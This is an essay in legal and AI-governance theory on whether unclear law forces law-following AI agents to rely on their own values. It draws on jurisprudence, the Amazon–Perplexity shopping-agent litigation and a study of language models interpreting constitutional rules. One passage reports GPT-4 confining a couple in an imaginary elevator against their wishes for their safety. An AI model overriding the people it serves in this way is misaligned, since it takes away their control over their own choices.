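# Whether unclear law hands value judgments back to an AI system bound to obey it

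## Why an AI would be bound by law, and what an unclear case does to the plan

Law-following AI is a proposal in AI governance for developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. An AI agent here is a system that carries out tasks for a person by acting through a computer: it browses websites, writes software, sends messages and spends money. Such a system needs some limit on its conduct because its user may want something harmful, or something harmless that the agent could get fastest by harmful means. Developers can supply that limit as a set of values, either written down or formed in training. Law-following AI would take the limit from public law instead.

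Law does not settle every case, however. Statutes contain vague words, rules conflict, and new technology produces situations that no legislature considered. An agent that meets such a case still has to act. The objection is that it will then decide by its own values, which restores the discretion that supporters of the proposal wanted to remove.

### What the proposal asks for

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should rigorously comply with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Within those limits, the agent remains loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for. The article calls agents without those limits "AI henchmen".

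Courts can already hold people liable for some of what their software does, and the proposal would not change that. Its supporters doubt that liability is enough, particularly when the state is the user. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives several reasons: officials have immunities, public funds pay the damages, and an AI agent would by default lack the fear of prison or disgrace that restrains a human official. Supporters therefore want to prevent unlawful acts through the AI's design as well as punish them afterwards.

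Much earlier writing on machines and law imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues abandon that assumption because current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. This is why unclear cases matter. A programmer who codes a rule must decide in advance what counts as a breach, whereas an agent that reads the statute itself must interpret it when acting, in a situation that nobody may have described beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipate this difficulty, since they expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases.

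### Four advantages claimed for law

AI safety researchers distinguish intent alignment from value alignment, and law-following AI sits between the two. An intent-aligned agent reliably does what its principal intended, so it offers no protection against a principal with bad intentions. A value-aligned agent also observes moral limits that the principal cannot override. Lawfare presents law as an alternative source of those limits. It claims that law has four advantages over moral values, but concedes that law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour.

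One reason is legitimacy, since elected legislatures make statutes and a company's list of principles has no comparable mandate. Law also has a short list of sources (constitutions, statutes and decided cases) that people with opposed moral views accept, and no written moral code has that standing. Legal prohibitions also tend to be more precise than moral ones, although legal drafting is often vague, according to the proceedings. Finally, law has established procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. People who disagree about a statute can go to court, and the court's ruling binds them.

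An unclear case weakens these advantages to different degrees. Precision is missing by definition. Legitimacy weakens because it depends on a legislature having made a choice, and the legislature may not have made one on the disputed point. The agreed sources remain, and an agent that must justify its conduct from a statute and a line of cases has less discretion than one that consults its own ethics. The procedures remain too, but they are slow. Courts mostly rule on what people have already done, while an agent has to decide before it acts, often within seconds.

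### Clear cases, penumbral cases and four kinds of doubt

The standard illustration of unclear law comes from H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, in his 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said such a rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it.

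A case is clear when competent lawyers agree that a rule does or does not apply. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a family car is a clear case, and so is a man on foot. Penumbral cases fall at the edge of a rule's wording, where competent lawyers can reasonably disagree. Many of the acts that worry supporters of law-following AI are clear cases. An agent doesn't need a theory of interpretation to know that it should refuse when a user tells it to steal card numbers and extort their owners. The proposal therefore keeps much of its value despite the objection from unclear law. How serious the objection is depends on how often agents face penumbral cases and how much is at stake in them.

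Law can be unclear in several ways, and they call for different kinds of judgment.

- Vagueness is the absence of a sharp boundary in a word. A ban on "excessive noise" after ten at night covers a rock band and does not cover a whispered conversation, but piano practice next door could fall on either side.
- Rules can conflict even when each is clear by itself. A privacy statute tells a firm to erase a customer's records on request, and a tax statute tells the same firm to keep them for six years.
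- A gap exists where no rule addresses the situation. An old inheritance statute divides an estate among a man's children and has no provision for a child conceived from his frozen sperm after his death.
- A contested standard hands the evaluation to whoever applies it. A driver must take "reasonable" care, and a judge or jury has to say how fast is too fast in fog.

The last kind matters most to the objection. A legislature could replace "excessive noise" with a decibel limit, but one that writes "reasonable" has usually avoided a precise rule on purpose, because it wants someone to weigh safety against convenience in each case. If an AI agent applies the standard, the law itself appears to require the agent to judge which matters more.

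Lawyers may disagree about a question because its answer is hard to find. A question is legally indeterminate only when the legal materials do not single out one answer, and legal philosophers dispute how common this is. The two cases can look alike to the agent, since in both it finds respectable arguments on each side in the sources.

### The objection in steps

The argument runs as follows, with the question that tests each step.

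1. *People bind an AI to law in order to keep its own values, and its developer's, out of its decisions.* A supporter can reply that the aim was only to shrink the part those values play. Whether that reply is good enough depends on whose values fill the choices that remain, and on who can inspect and correct them.
2. *The law does not settle some of the cases the AI will meet.* This is a claim in legal theory, and it stands or falls with the dispute over whether hard cases have right answers. It also has a practical side, because an AI can give unclear cases special treatment only if it can recognise them.
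3. *In those cases the AI must still act or refrain.* Two remedies bear on this step: a fixed habit of holding back when in doubt, and a duty to ask a human and wait. Each has to show that it avoids the choice and does not merely make it in another form.
4. *Whatever then decides the matter is a value judgment*, meaning a judgment about which outcome or interest matters more, made by the one deciding and not merely reported as someone else's. An AI that adopts a named authority's reading, or predicts what a court would decide, claims to be reporting. The test is whether it can do either without weighing the interests itself.
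5. *So the AI's own values return.* Experiments on language models can show what in fact moves a model's reading of an unclear rule, whether that is its values, the wording of the prompt or something closer to chance.

The inference from the fourth step to the fifth is weak. Suppose a developer programs an agent to toss a coin whenever it finds the law unclear. The agent then makes no value judgment in the case at hand, although the developer made one in choosing the coin. More sensible rules for handling doubt work the same way. Somebody still weighs the interests, but the developer, a regulator or a court may do so in advance and in public. The objection succeeds in full only if no such arrangement can handle every unclear case. If one can handle most of them, the objection applies only to the rest.

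### An agent in a shop that has banned it

A customer tells an AI agent to find and buy a kettle through her account with a large online store. The agent uses a browser on a virtual computer, which runs on its developer's servers, and logs in with her password. The store's terms of use forbid AI agents, and the store has told the developer to keep its agent away.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking statute, imposes criminal and civil liability on anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization". The customer may log in to her own account. If the agent logs in for her, against the store's express wishes, is the access unauthorized?

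Three lines of precedent bear on the answer, and they support different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a rival social network that had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission. Wu (2026) recounts in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the court held that once Facebook had revoked its permission, Power needed authorization from Facebook as well as from the users, so by that reasoning the customer's consent is not enough.

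*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the customer's side its strongest support. A police sergeant took money to run a licence-plate search, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, since he was entitled to enter the database and the policy restricted only his purpose. The Court treated authorization as a gate that is either up or down. Wu argues that a store's objection to an agent is the same type of restriction, because the customer's gate is up and the store is objecting to her choice of tool. But the Court expressly left open whether limits other than a login count as gates, so Wu's argument goes further than the ruling.

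In its second *hiQ v. LinkedIn* decision, in 2022, the Ninth Circuit considered a company that copied public profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. At a preliminary stage, the court found serious doubt about whether "without authorization" applies at all to pages that anyone can open without a password. This helps an agent that compares kettles on public product pages but does little for one that logs in and pays.

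A dispute close to the example has been in court since November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in shopping assistant. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told the company before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon block the assistant.

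In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet AI agent from accessing Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* calls the order the first extension of the *Power Ventures* approach to AI agents. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a press report on Stockopedia. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on August 4. It reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because her browser communicates with them and Perplexity's servers do not. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal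 statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

More than a year after Amazon sued Perplexity, the litigation, which is the established procedure for settling the dispute, is still under way. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. On December 1, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go forward (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

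The August decision provisionally answers the question, in the western states, for an assistant that works inside the customer's own browser. It does not answer the question for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, which is why the kettle-buying agent in this example is set up that way. The judges ruled on who "accessed" Amazon's computers and did not decide whether the access was authorized. They also left open whether, on different evidence, a provider's control over its agent could amount to accessing the store's computers. Wu observes that developers are increasingly moving agents onto their own servers, so the unsettled case may become the common one.

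Software found to be a tool has no duties under the statute, but O'Keefe and colleagues, in their plan for law-following AI, want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those of humans. An agent built on that plan might have to ask what the statute would require of a human in its place, such as a friend whom the customer sends to shop with her password. The friend is a separate visitor, and *Power Ventures* suggests that a separate visitor needs the store's permission. Under the same plan, the agent could instead ask whether the customer or the developer would be breaking the law, which is more likely to have a favourable answer. The statute doesn't specify which question the agent should ask.

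Both sides have substantial interests. The customer saves time and gets to use her own account with the software she prefers. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August opinion that the ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. The customer also has an interest in not accidentally committing a crime. Eric Goldman, commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, warns that if websites can use their terms to create legal barriers, people will need to check whether they have permission to visit every service they use.

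Amazon wants control over its own computers, and part of its case concerns customers' safety. When it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, it complained that the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Amazon also made a commercial complaint, that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. It runs its own agent that buys from other retailers' sites. Goldman thinks site owners need a legal power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need.

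At the login page, the agent has two seemingly lawful options. It can follow the reasoning of *Van Buren* and buy the kettle if it gives most weight to the customer's control of her account, or follow *Power Ventures* and stop if it gives most weight to the store's control of its computers. Neither Congress nor the Ninth Circuit has yet decided which approach applies to this kind of agent.

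## Whether the law has an answer in hard cases, and whether finding it takes moral judgment

If a court ever decides whether the shopping agent may log in, it will probably write its ruling as though the law already contained the answer. If the law did contain it, an agent that acts today is right or wrong about the law, even though nobody can yet prove which. If the court instead makes new law, no answer existed when the agent had to act. The objection from unclear law assumes that courts sometimes make new law.

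The US Supreme Court divided over whether unclear law always has an answer in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether courts must accept a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority held that they need not, because every statute has a "single, best meaning", however hard it is to find. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes do not settle the question, leaving a policy choice. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, calls the majority's view formalism and the dissent's view realism. He reports that legal scholars broadly agree with the realists, but argues that they are too confident.

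Formalism alone would not defeat the objection, because an agent might have to weigh interests to find the law's answer, and its own values would then still guide its conduct. A theory of hard cases helps law-following AI only if it supplies answers that an agent can reach without that weighing.

### Hart, Kelsen and Raz on the judge's choice

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained penumbral cases by pointing to two handicaps of the people who write rules, which Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes as "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". A town council that bans vehicles from a park cannot foresee everything that people will bring there. Since it never thought of an electric toy car, it never decided whether children's pleasure is worth some loss of quiet. When a child turns up with one, the council has no aim on that point for a court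 to consult, so the court has to balance the competing interests itself.

In "Discretion", a paper that he wrote at Harvard in 1956 and that the Harvard Law Review published in 2013, Hart placed discretion between following a clear rule and acting on a whim. In his view, a judge with discretion must give reasons that others can assess, even where several decisions would be reasonable.

Each decision also narrows the choices left to later courts. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) stresses this part of Hart's account. A ruling on scooters guides a later court's ruling on skateboards, and over time precedents clarify much of the penumbra. AI agents benefit from these precedents where people have litigated for decades, and benefit least when they do something new, such as shopping under a customer's login from a server in another state.

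On Hart's view, then, an agent in a penumbral case chooses an answer. It can choose carefully and explain its choice, but it will not find the answer by reading more cases.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought such choices arise throughout the law. His *Pure Theory of Law* (1934, much enlarged in 1960) compares a legal rule to a frame with several permissible readings inside it. In his view, legal scholars can list those readings but cannot rank them. A court picks one by an act of will, which moral or political standards may guide. Even a plain order leaves some choices open, since an officer told to arrest a man still decides when and where to do it.

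By that measure, an agent makes many choices that the law leaves open, such as which of two kettles to suggest, and nobody has reason to object. Problems arise when people disagree about which choices the law leaves open, so that some think the agent's choice is lawful and others think it is a crime.

Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, gave a narrower account of where the law leaves questions open. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), he argued that gaps arise where legal language is vague, or where rules conflict and the law does not rank them. In his view, the law's silence does not create a gap, because an act that no rule prohibits is lawful.

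### What closure rules settle

Lawyers call a rule that settles cases the law doesn't specifically address a closure rule. The familiar version is "what is not prohibited is permitted". It lets an AI agent act in many ordinary cases without a theory of hard cases. For example, no statute mentions AI systems that compare kettle reviews, so the rule permits an agent to compare them.

The maxim that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit does not help when they dispute what a prohibition covers. Amazon and its customer can both accept the maxim and still disagree about whether a ban on access "without authorization" covers her agent. The maxim applies only after someone has answered that question. The case of the child conceived from a dead man's frozen sperm raises the same difficulty, because courts could disagree about whether the inheritance statute is silent about such children.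 One court could hold that it is silent and therefore gives them nothing. Another could hold that it covers them because they are the man's children.

What the law allows by default also depends on who is acting. Private people may do what no law forbids, whereas public officials generally may act only where the law gives them the power. O'Keefe and colleagues most want to see law-following AI in government, where agents would start from the stricter default. Lawyers would still disagree about how far each power extends.

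Capps defends a more ambitious closure rule. Courts place a burden of persuasion on one party, usually the one asking the court to do something, and that party loses unless it shows that its position is correct. He argues that the burden applies to questions of law as well as questions of fact. Suppose an ordinance bans yellow houses and a town sues the owner of a house whose colour lies on the border between yellow and orange. On a common philosophical account of vagueness, the statement that the house is yellow is then neither true nor false. The town therefore cannot show that it is true, and the owner wins. (Capps accepts that on a rival account, which treats the statement as both true and false, the town would win.)

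Realists have replied that the border of the borderline zone is vague too, and that the law may be unclear about who bears the burden. Capps thinks the rule can handle both objections. However many layers of vagueness there are, the town still has to show that the house is yellow. If the law on burdens is unclear, the party asking the court to act must also show that the burden falls on its opponent.

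If this works, a court could decide every vague case without asking which outcome is better. But Capps cites William Baude and Stephen Sachs, who concede that closure rules can fail to settle a case, and Adam Samaha, who denies that civil cases have a universal tiebreaker for questions of interpretation. A court also has to weigh the arguments and find them equal before it can use a tiebreaker, and Capps grants that an exact tie is no easier to recognise than a slight advantage for one side. He observes that courts rarely use burdens of persuasion to break legal ties and instead find one side's arguments a little stronger.

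Another problem for an agent is that no lawsuit exists when it acts. It could imagine one in which either Amazon sues the customer or a prosecutor charges her. In both cases doubt about the statute should count in her favour, so the agent would buy the kettle. A different agent, whose developer has told it to avoid anything that might be a crime, would respond to the same doubt by stopping. Neither agent weighs the customer's interests against the store's, because each follows a closure rule and the person who chose that rule has already weighed them.

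### Dworkin's right answer

Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, denied that judges make law when the rules don't settle a case. In his 1967 essay "The Model of Rules", he separated two senses of "discretion". A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must use judgment but the order sets a standard he can fail to meet. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, he has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing them. Dworkin thought that judges exercise weak discretion all the time and that Hart was wrong to say they also have strong discretion.

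Dworkin's evidence was that judges rely on principles as well as rules. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that such principles are part of the law and bind judges even where the rules do not settle the case.

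In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin says that a judge finds the answer by looking for an interpretation that fits past decisions. If more than one fits well enough, she adopts the one that gives those decisions the best moral justification. His main example is the English case *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*. About two hours after a road accident, a woman went to a hospital, found her family injured and one daughter dead, and then suffered a psychiatric illness. Earlier courts had compensated relatives who saw an accident or came upon the scene at once. The question was whether she should be compensated too, although she had been miles away from the accident.

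Caputo notes that Dworkin used the case to show that several plausible resolutions can be reasonably consistent with earlier decisions. One principle would make careless drivers pay for all the harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Another would do the same but limit damages that would be ruinous and out of proportion to the driver's fault. In Dworkin's view, the judge must decide which principle is fairer, and if she is right, that principle was already the law.

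An agent built on Dworkin's theory would never be allowed to invent law, which gives supporters of law-following AI a reason to reject the objection's second step, that the law leaves some cases unsettled. But the agent would still need a view about what is fair between an injured bystander and a careless driver. In the case of the store's login page, someone likewise has to judge whether laws on computer access are best justified as protection against break-ins or as an owner's general right to keep visitors out.

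On Dworkin's theory, the law has an answer even in hard cases, but finding it takes moral judgment. Two agents with the same case reports and different moral views could therefore report different law, even if both applied his method consistently. Dworkin would say that at most one of them is right, but that does little to help a regulator who wants to know in advance what the agents will do, and who turned to law to avoid depending on their moral views.

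### Capps's defence of formalism

Capps reaches a conclusion like Dworkin's without making morality part of all law. He accepts that law is fundamentally a social practice, but argues, tentatively, that American law still directs judges to an outcome in all or nearly all cases. By "directs" he means that a competent judge can at least make an educated guess at the correct outcome. A rule that requires someone to guess a randomly generated number does not direct them in this sense, because it has a correct answer but gives no guidance for finding it.

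Capps draws part of his evidence from judicial discipline. Authorities in New York in 1983 and Virginia in 2007 sanctioned judges who had tossed coins to decide cases. If the law gave no answer in close cases, Capps argues, tossing a coin would be as lawful as any other method. Raz had suggested that a judge in this position has a professional duty to choose the morally best outcome. Capps answers that a judge's professional duty is a legal duty, so if one outcome is morally best, the law requires the judge to choose it.

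A realist could reply that judges have a duty to give reasons that deal with the parties' arguments, which would rule out coin tosses without determining who wins. Capps objects to related proposals on the ground that when the considerations are balanced, any decision will be arbitrary, so the law cannot forbid arbitrary decisions. But written reasons are useful even then, because they allow the losing party to appeal and the public to look for bias. The coin-toss cases show that judges must reason their way to a decision, which is less than Capps needs.

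Capps's view of what counts as law matters more for an AI. He argues that officials have a legal duty, which he calls the Public Trust Rule, to serve the common good when they use any discretion that other rules leave them. The rule turns many open questions into legal ones, but the judge must work out for herself what the common good requires. Capps concedes that this may look like "an empty victory" to anyone who wanted the law to limit judges' reliance on their own policy views.

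He replies that laws seldom explicitly grant judges discretion. But he relies on the Public Trust Rule to settle any contradictions between legal rules that courts cannot otherwise resolve. And when a legal test lists several factors without giving their weights, he refers judges to value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and how goods compare. The Public Trust Rule is a duty of officials, so it would not obviously apply to an agent buying kettles. A legislature could extend it to such agents, but a statute requiring them to serve the common good whenever the law is unclear would leave them to make the value judgments that the objection predicts.

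Tests that weigh one interest against another show how much a judge contributes. Federal courts, for example, weigh burdens on voters against a state's reasons for imposing them. Capps imagines a series of laws on polling hours. A law that keeps polls open from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. is clearly valid, and one that closes them at 6:01 a.m. clearly is not. Many philosophers think that in the middle of the series neither interest outweighs the other. Capps defends epistemicism, the view that the balance tips at some exact minute, although nobody can know which. He argues mainly that a middle zone would need two sharp boundaries, which are no more plausible than a single cutoff.

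If he is right, the law settles every closing time in the series, and the judge has to estimate the answer. Capps compares her to a cook who cuts two tablespoons of butter by eye. The comparison fails in one respect, because the cook can check the result on a kitchen scale, but no instrument measures how much inconvenience to voters equals a given saving on staff. According to Capps, the judge draws on whatever practical wisdom she has accumulated in her life. An AI's nearest equivalent is the dispositions it got from training, which supporters of law-following AI hoped not to rely on.

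An observer could hardly tell a judge who chooses for good reasons, as Hart describes, from one who estimates a hidden answer, as Capps describes. The difference would matter more to a developer, because an agent built on Hart's view can reach a point where further legal research is useless, and it should then say so and hand the question to someone else. An agent built on Dworkin's or Capps's view almost never reaches that point, so it would keep interpreting and present more of its own conclusions as law.

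### Reporting values and acting on them

An agent can use other people's moral judgments in legal reasoning instead of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues write in a footnote that law-following agents will need, at a minimum, "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the content of the law. Such reasoning establishes which moral standards people hold, without adopting them. They do not rule out that agents should also reason morally for themselves.

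A person can state a norm that he does not hold. In Raz's example, a Catholic expert in rabbinical law can correctly tell an Orthodox Jewish friend what he may not eat, whatever the expert himself believes about food. An agent could treat the duty to drive with "reasonable" care the same way, by finding out what speed drivers, insurers and past juries have considered too fast in fog and driving more slowly than that. The objection's fourth step, that whatever decides an unclear case is a value judgment, would then fail for this case, because the agent only reported a judgment that other people had made.

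Reporting is harder when there is no settled view to report. The friend might ask about lab-grown meat, which the old sources do not mention and rabbis disagree about. The expert must then decide which comparison is closest and which concerns matter most within the tradition. This takes his own judgment but need not involve his own values, since he is still asking what follows from commitments he doesn't share. An agent can approach a new legal question in a similar way. How far the result still counts as a report depends on how much the existing commitments settle.

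Disagreement within the community is a more serious obstacle. Retailers and shoppers may well hold different views about AI agents in online stores, and an agent that reports "the community's values" has to decide whose views count and how much. It could follow the majority, but majority rule is a contestable way to settle a disagreement about values, and someone has to choose it, whether the agent, its developer or a legislature.

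An agent that reasons only descriptively also cannot fully apply Dworkin's method. Dworkin distinguished the principles that a community's laws and institutions presuppose from the opinions that most of its members hold. A survey can discover those opinions, but it cannot determine which principle best justifies the decisions on psychiatric injury, because Dworkin's judge has to ask which principle really is better. The agent could instead work out what a judge with certain stated moral views would conclude. That conclusion would again be descriptive, and the values in it would come from whoever chose the judge's views.

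Developers sometimes train language models on written principles, and Caputo cites research by Kundu and colleagues showing that this leaves the model to interpret the principles by its own opaque sense of what the words mean. Even an instruction simply to report a community's values would be open to the same problem. Caputo also notes that language models tend to reproduce the views that are most common in their training data. An agent asked what people in Ohio regard as reasonable care might describe the opinions of whoever writes most on the internet.

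That would be a false report, and someone with good survey data could correct it. This gives descriptive reasoning an advantage over moral reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or only rationalising what it meant to do. An auditor can test a claim about what people believe against evidence. If the agent claims instead that one principle is fairer than another, the auditor can check the agent's reasoning but has no comparable evidence about the conclusion.

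### Judges must decide, and agents often need not

Hart, Dworkin and Capps wrote mainly about judges, who usually have to give an answer. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Under article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, if no statutory provision applies, the court follows customary law, and if there is no custom either, it applies the rule it would make as legislator, guided by established scholarship and case law. The Swiss legislature expressly gave its judges a power much like the one Hart described.

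A *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") is a court's declaration that it cannot decide a case because there is no applicable law. National legal systems generally forbid courts from doing this. The International Court of Justice came close in 1996, when it said it could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its own survival were at stake. That was an advisory opinion, so no claimant was left without a judgment.

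Judges have a duty to decide because they have no neutral course. If a claimant demands money and the judge declines to rule, the defendant keeps the money and has in effect won. An agent that runs errands usually hasn't been asked to settle anyone's rights. It can stop at the login page and explain why, and the customer can buy the kettle herself in a few minutes. It can also ask the store for permission or shop somewhere that admits agents. The law seldom requires anyone to perform an act whose legality is in doubt, so an agent that stops will usually comply with the law under either reading.

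Kelsen also pointed out that when a court chooses a reading of a vague rule, its choice binds the parties. A private person has to choose a reading too in order to obey the rule, but a court may later reject hers and treat what she did as an offence. An agent that picks a reading of the anti-hacking statute therefore has less power than the word "discretion" suggests, because a court may reject that reading and the agent's customer may bear the consequences.

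The objection's third step, that the AI must still act or refrain, remains true, but it matters much less in ordinary commerce. Refraining there is usually lawful and sacrifices little, and the agent need not decide whether the store or the customer has the better claim. Refraining still affects them, since it gives the store what it wants. Constant caution is also not obviously good for the law. In a 1968 essay on people who resisted the military draft, Dworkin argued against treating every doubtful law as valid, partly because courts develop the law by hearing from people who have challenged it.

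Other agents have no neutral option either. If a firm's agent faces the conflict between the privacy statute and the tax statute, waiting means keeping the customer's records. An agent driving in fog has to choose a speed, and stopping on a motorway may be the most dangerous choice.

Agents that decide claims for a government are closest to judges. Suppose a disability benefit goes to people who are "unable to work", and an applicant can work two hours a day from her bed. The agent may be able to pass her case to a human official. If it instead declines to decide, she gets no money, just as if it had ruled against her. Some government jobs would therefore give law-following AI a judge's duty to decide.

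## What language models do when a rule is unclear

An agent that must decide whether someone who can work two hours a day is "unable to work" will lean toward one answer. If the objection from unclear law is right, that leaning will express the agent's own values. Researchers can test this by giving language models unclear rules and comparing their answers with each other and with people's answers.

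The comparisons are hard to interpret. Two models may disagree about a rule because they rank the interests at stake differently, as the objection predicts. They may also disagree because one reads words more broadly whatever is at stake, or because of incidental details such as how the researcher phrased the question. Even when models agree, they may share a bias, because developers train them on much of the same text.

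### Five models judging the same rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Those laws forbid a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. The rules had not changed, and GPT-4 had weighed freedom against safety to apply them.

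One conversation shows that this can happen, but not how often models disagree about a rule. To measure that, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a developer uses in training. They rephrased the principles as commands and collected real conversations between people and a chatbot. Five other models then judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. All five judged 1,000 conversations under every rule, and 5,000 under the five rules that divided them most.

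The study measures disagreement by Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly a set of answers is divided. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, the disagreement about one conversation is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If all five models agree, D is 0. If four answer yes and one answers no, *p* is 0.8 and D is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97. D reaches its maximum of 1 only with an even split, which is impossible with five models.

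He and colleagues average D over all the conversations to get a score for each rule. Suppose that, out of ten conversations, the models agree on six, split four to one on three, and split three to two on one. The rule then scores 0.31. A single dissenter adds about three-quarters as much to the score as a three-to-two split, and the score doesn't show which model dissented or why.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others about more than half of the conversations. For two rules, it was more than 85 percent of the conversations. One requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Few statutes are that vague, and courts have usually clarified the ones that are, so models would probably disagree less about most laws.

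The yes-or-no format may also have inflated the figures, because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. A model asked whether a soup recipe clearly recognizes a right to equality could answer no because the recipe doesn't mention equality, or yes because nothing in it conflicts with equality. Either answer would be weak evidence of the model's values.

Another result in the study supports this explanation. He and colleagues had one of the five models judge cases under each rule using twelve methods of interpretation, one at a time. Its judgments under the equality rule hardly changed across methods, although the five models had disagreed about that rule more than almost any other. Their disagreement therefore probably came from something other than their methods of interpretation, perhaps from different starting assumptions about what to answer when a rule barely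 applies.

### Reading habits, and what instructions change

The study also tested whether models have a default way of reading rules. The researchers told each model to read a rule narrowly, keeping close to its text, and then broadly, following its purpose. They selected the conversations in which the two instructions produced opposite answers, and checked which answer the model had given without either instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading.

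However, whether the models read a rule broadly or narrowly depended on the rule. Most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, while broad readings dominated completely for a rule on minimising existential risks to humanity. A tendency to find that replies comply could explain both results, because a narrow reading of a ban on harm lets more replies pass, and a broad reading of what counts as minimising a risk may do the same. If so, the models would be lenient and would have no general preference for a rule's purpose over its text.

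Judges limit their own freedom with canons, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. For their test, He and colleagues adapted ten canons from *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and added the broad and narrow methods, for twelve in total. They then gave all five models the same method and measured disagreement again on the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

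Limiting interpreters to fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He et al. also argue that it cannot, at least in principle. If eleven methods lead to yes and one leads to no, the entropy of the answers is 0.41. If a developer then permits only two methods and they give opposite answers, the entropy rises to 1, because disagreement depends on which methods are permitted as well as how many.

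Telling a model to read rules broadly or narrowly also reversed many of the judgments it had made without instructions. Leanings that one sentence in a prompt can reverse are weak, which makes them easier for a developer to control. But the instruction then determines the outcome in those cases, so whoever chooses the method of interpretation, like whoever chooses a closure rule, has already favoured some interests over others.

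Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One model proposed new wordings, and a second model judged replies under each wording using twelve different methods. The researchers kept the wordings that reduced disagreement. On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy of five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. For example, a command to "respect everyone's privacy", independence, property and other rights became a command not to infringe them.

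Under the new wording, the soup recipe easily passes because it infringes nobody's privacy. But a duty to respect privacy might require a chatbot to warn a user who is about to publish a friend's medical records, while a duty not to infringe privacy might not. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning for the wordings that He and colleagues selected. The researchers accept that a more consistent rule may still differ from what its author intended. They tested the new wordings on only one judging model, so other models might not agree about them.

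### Which principle wins when principles conflict

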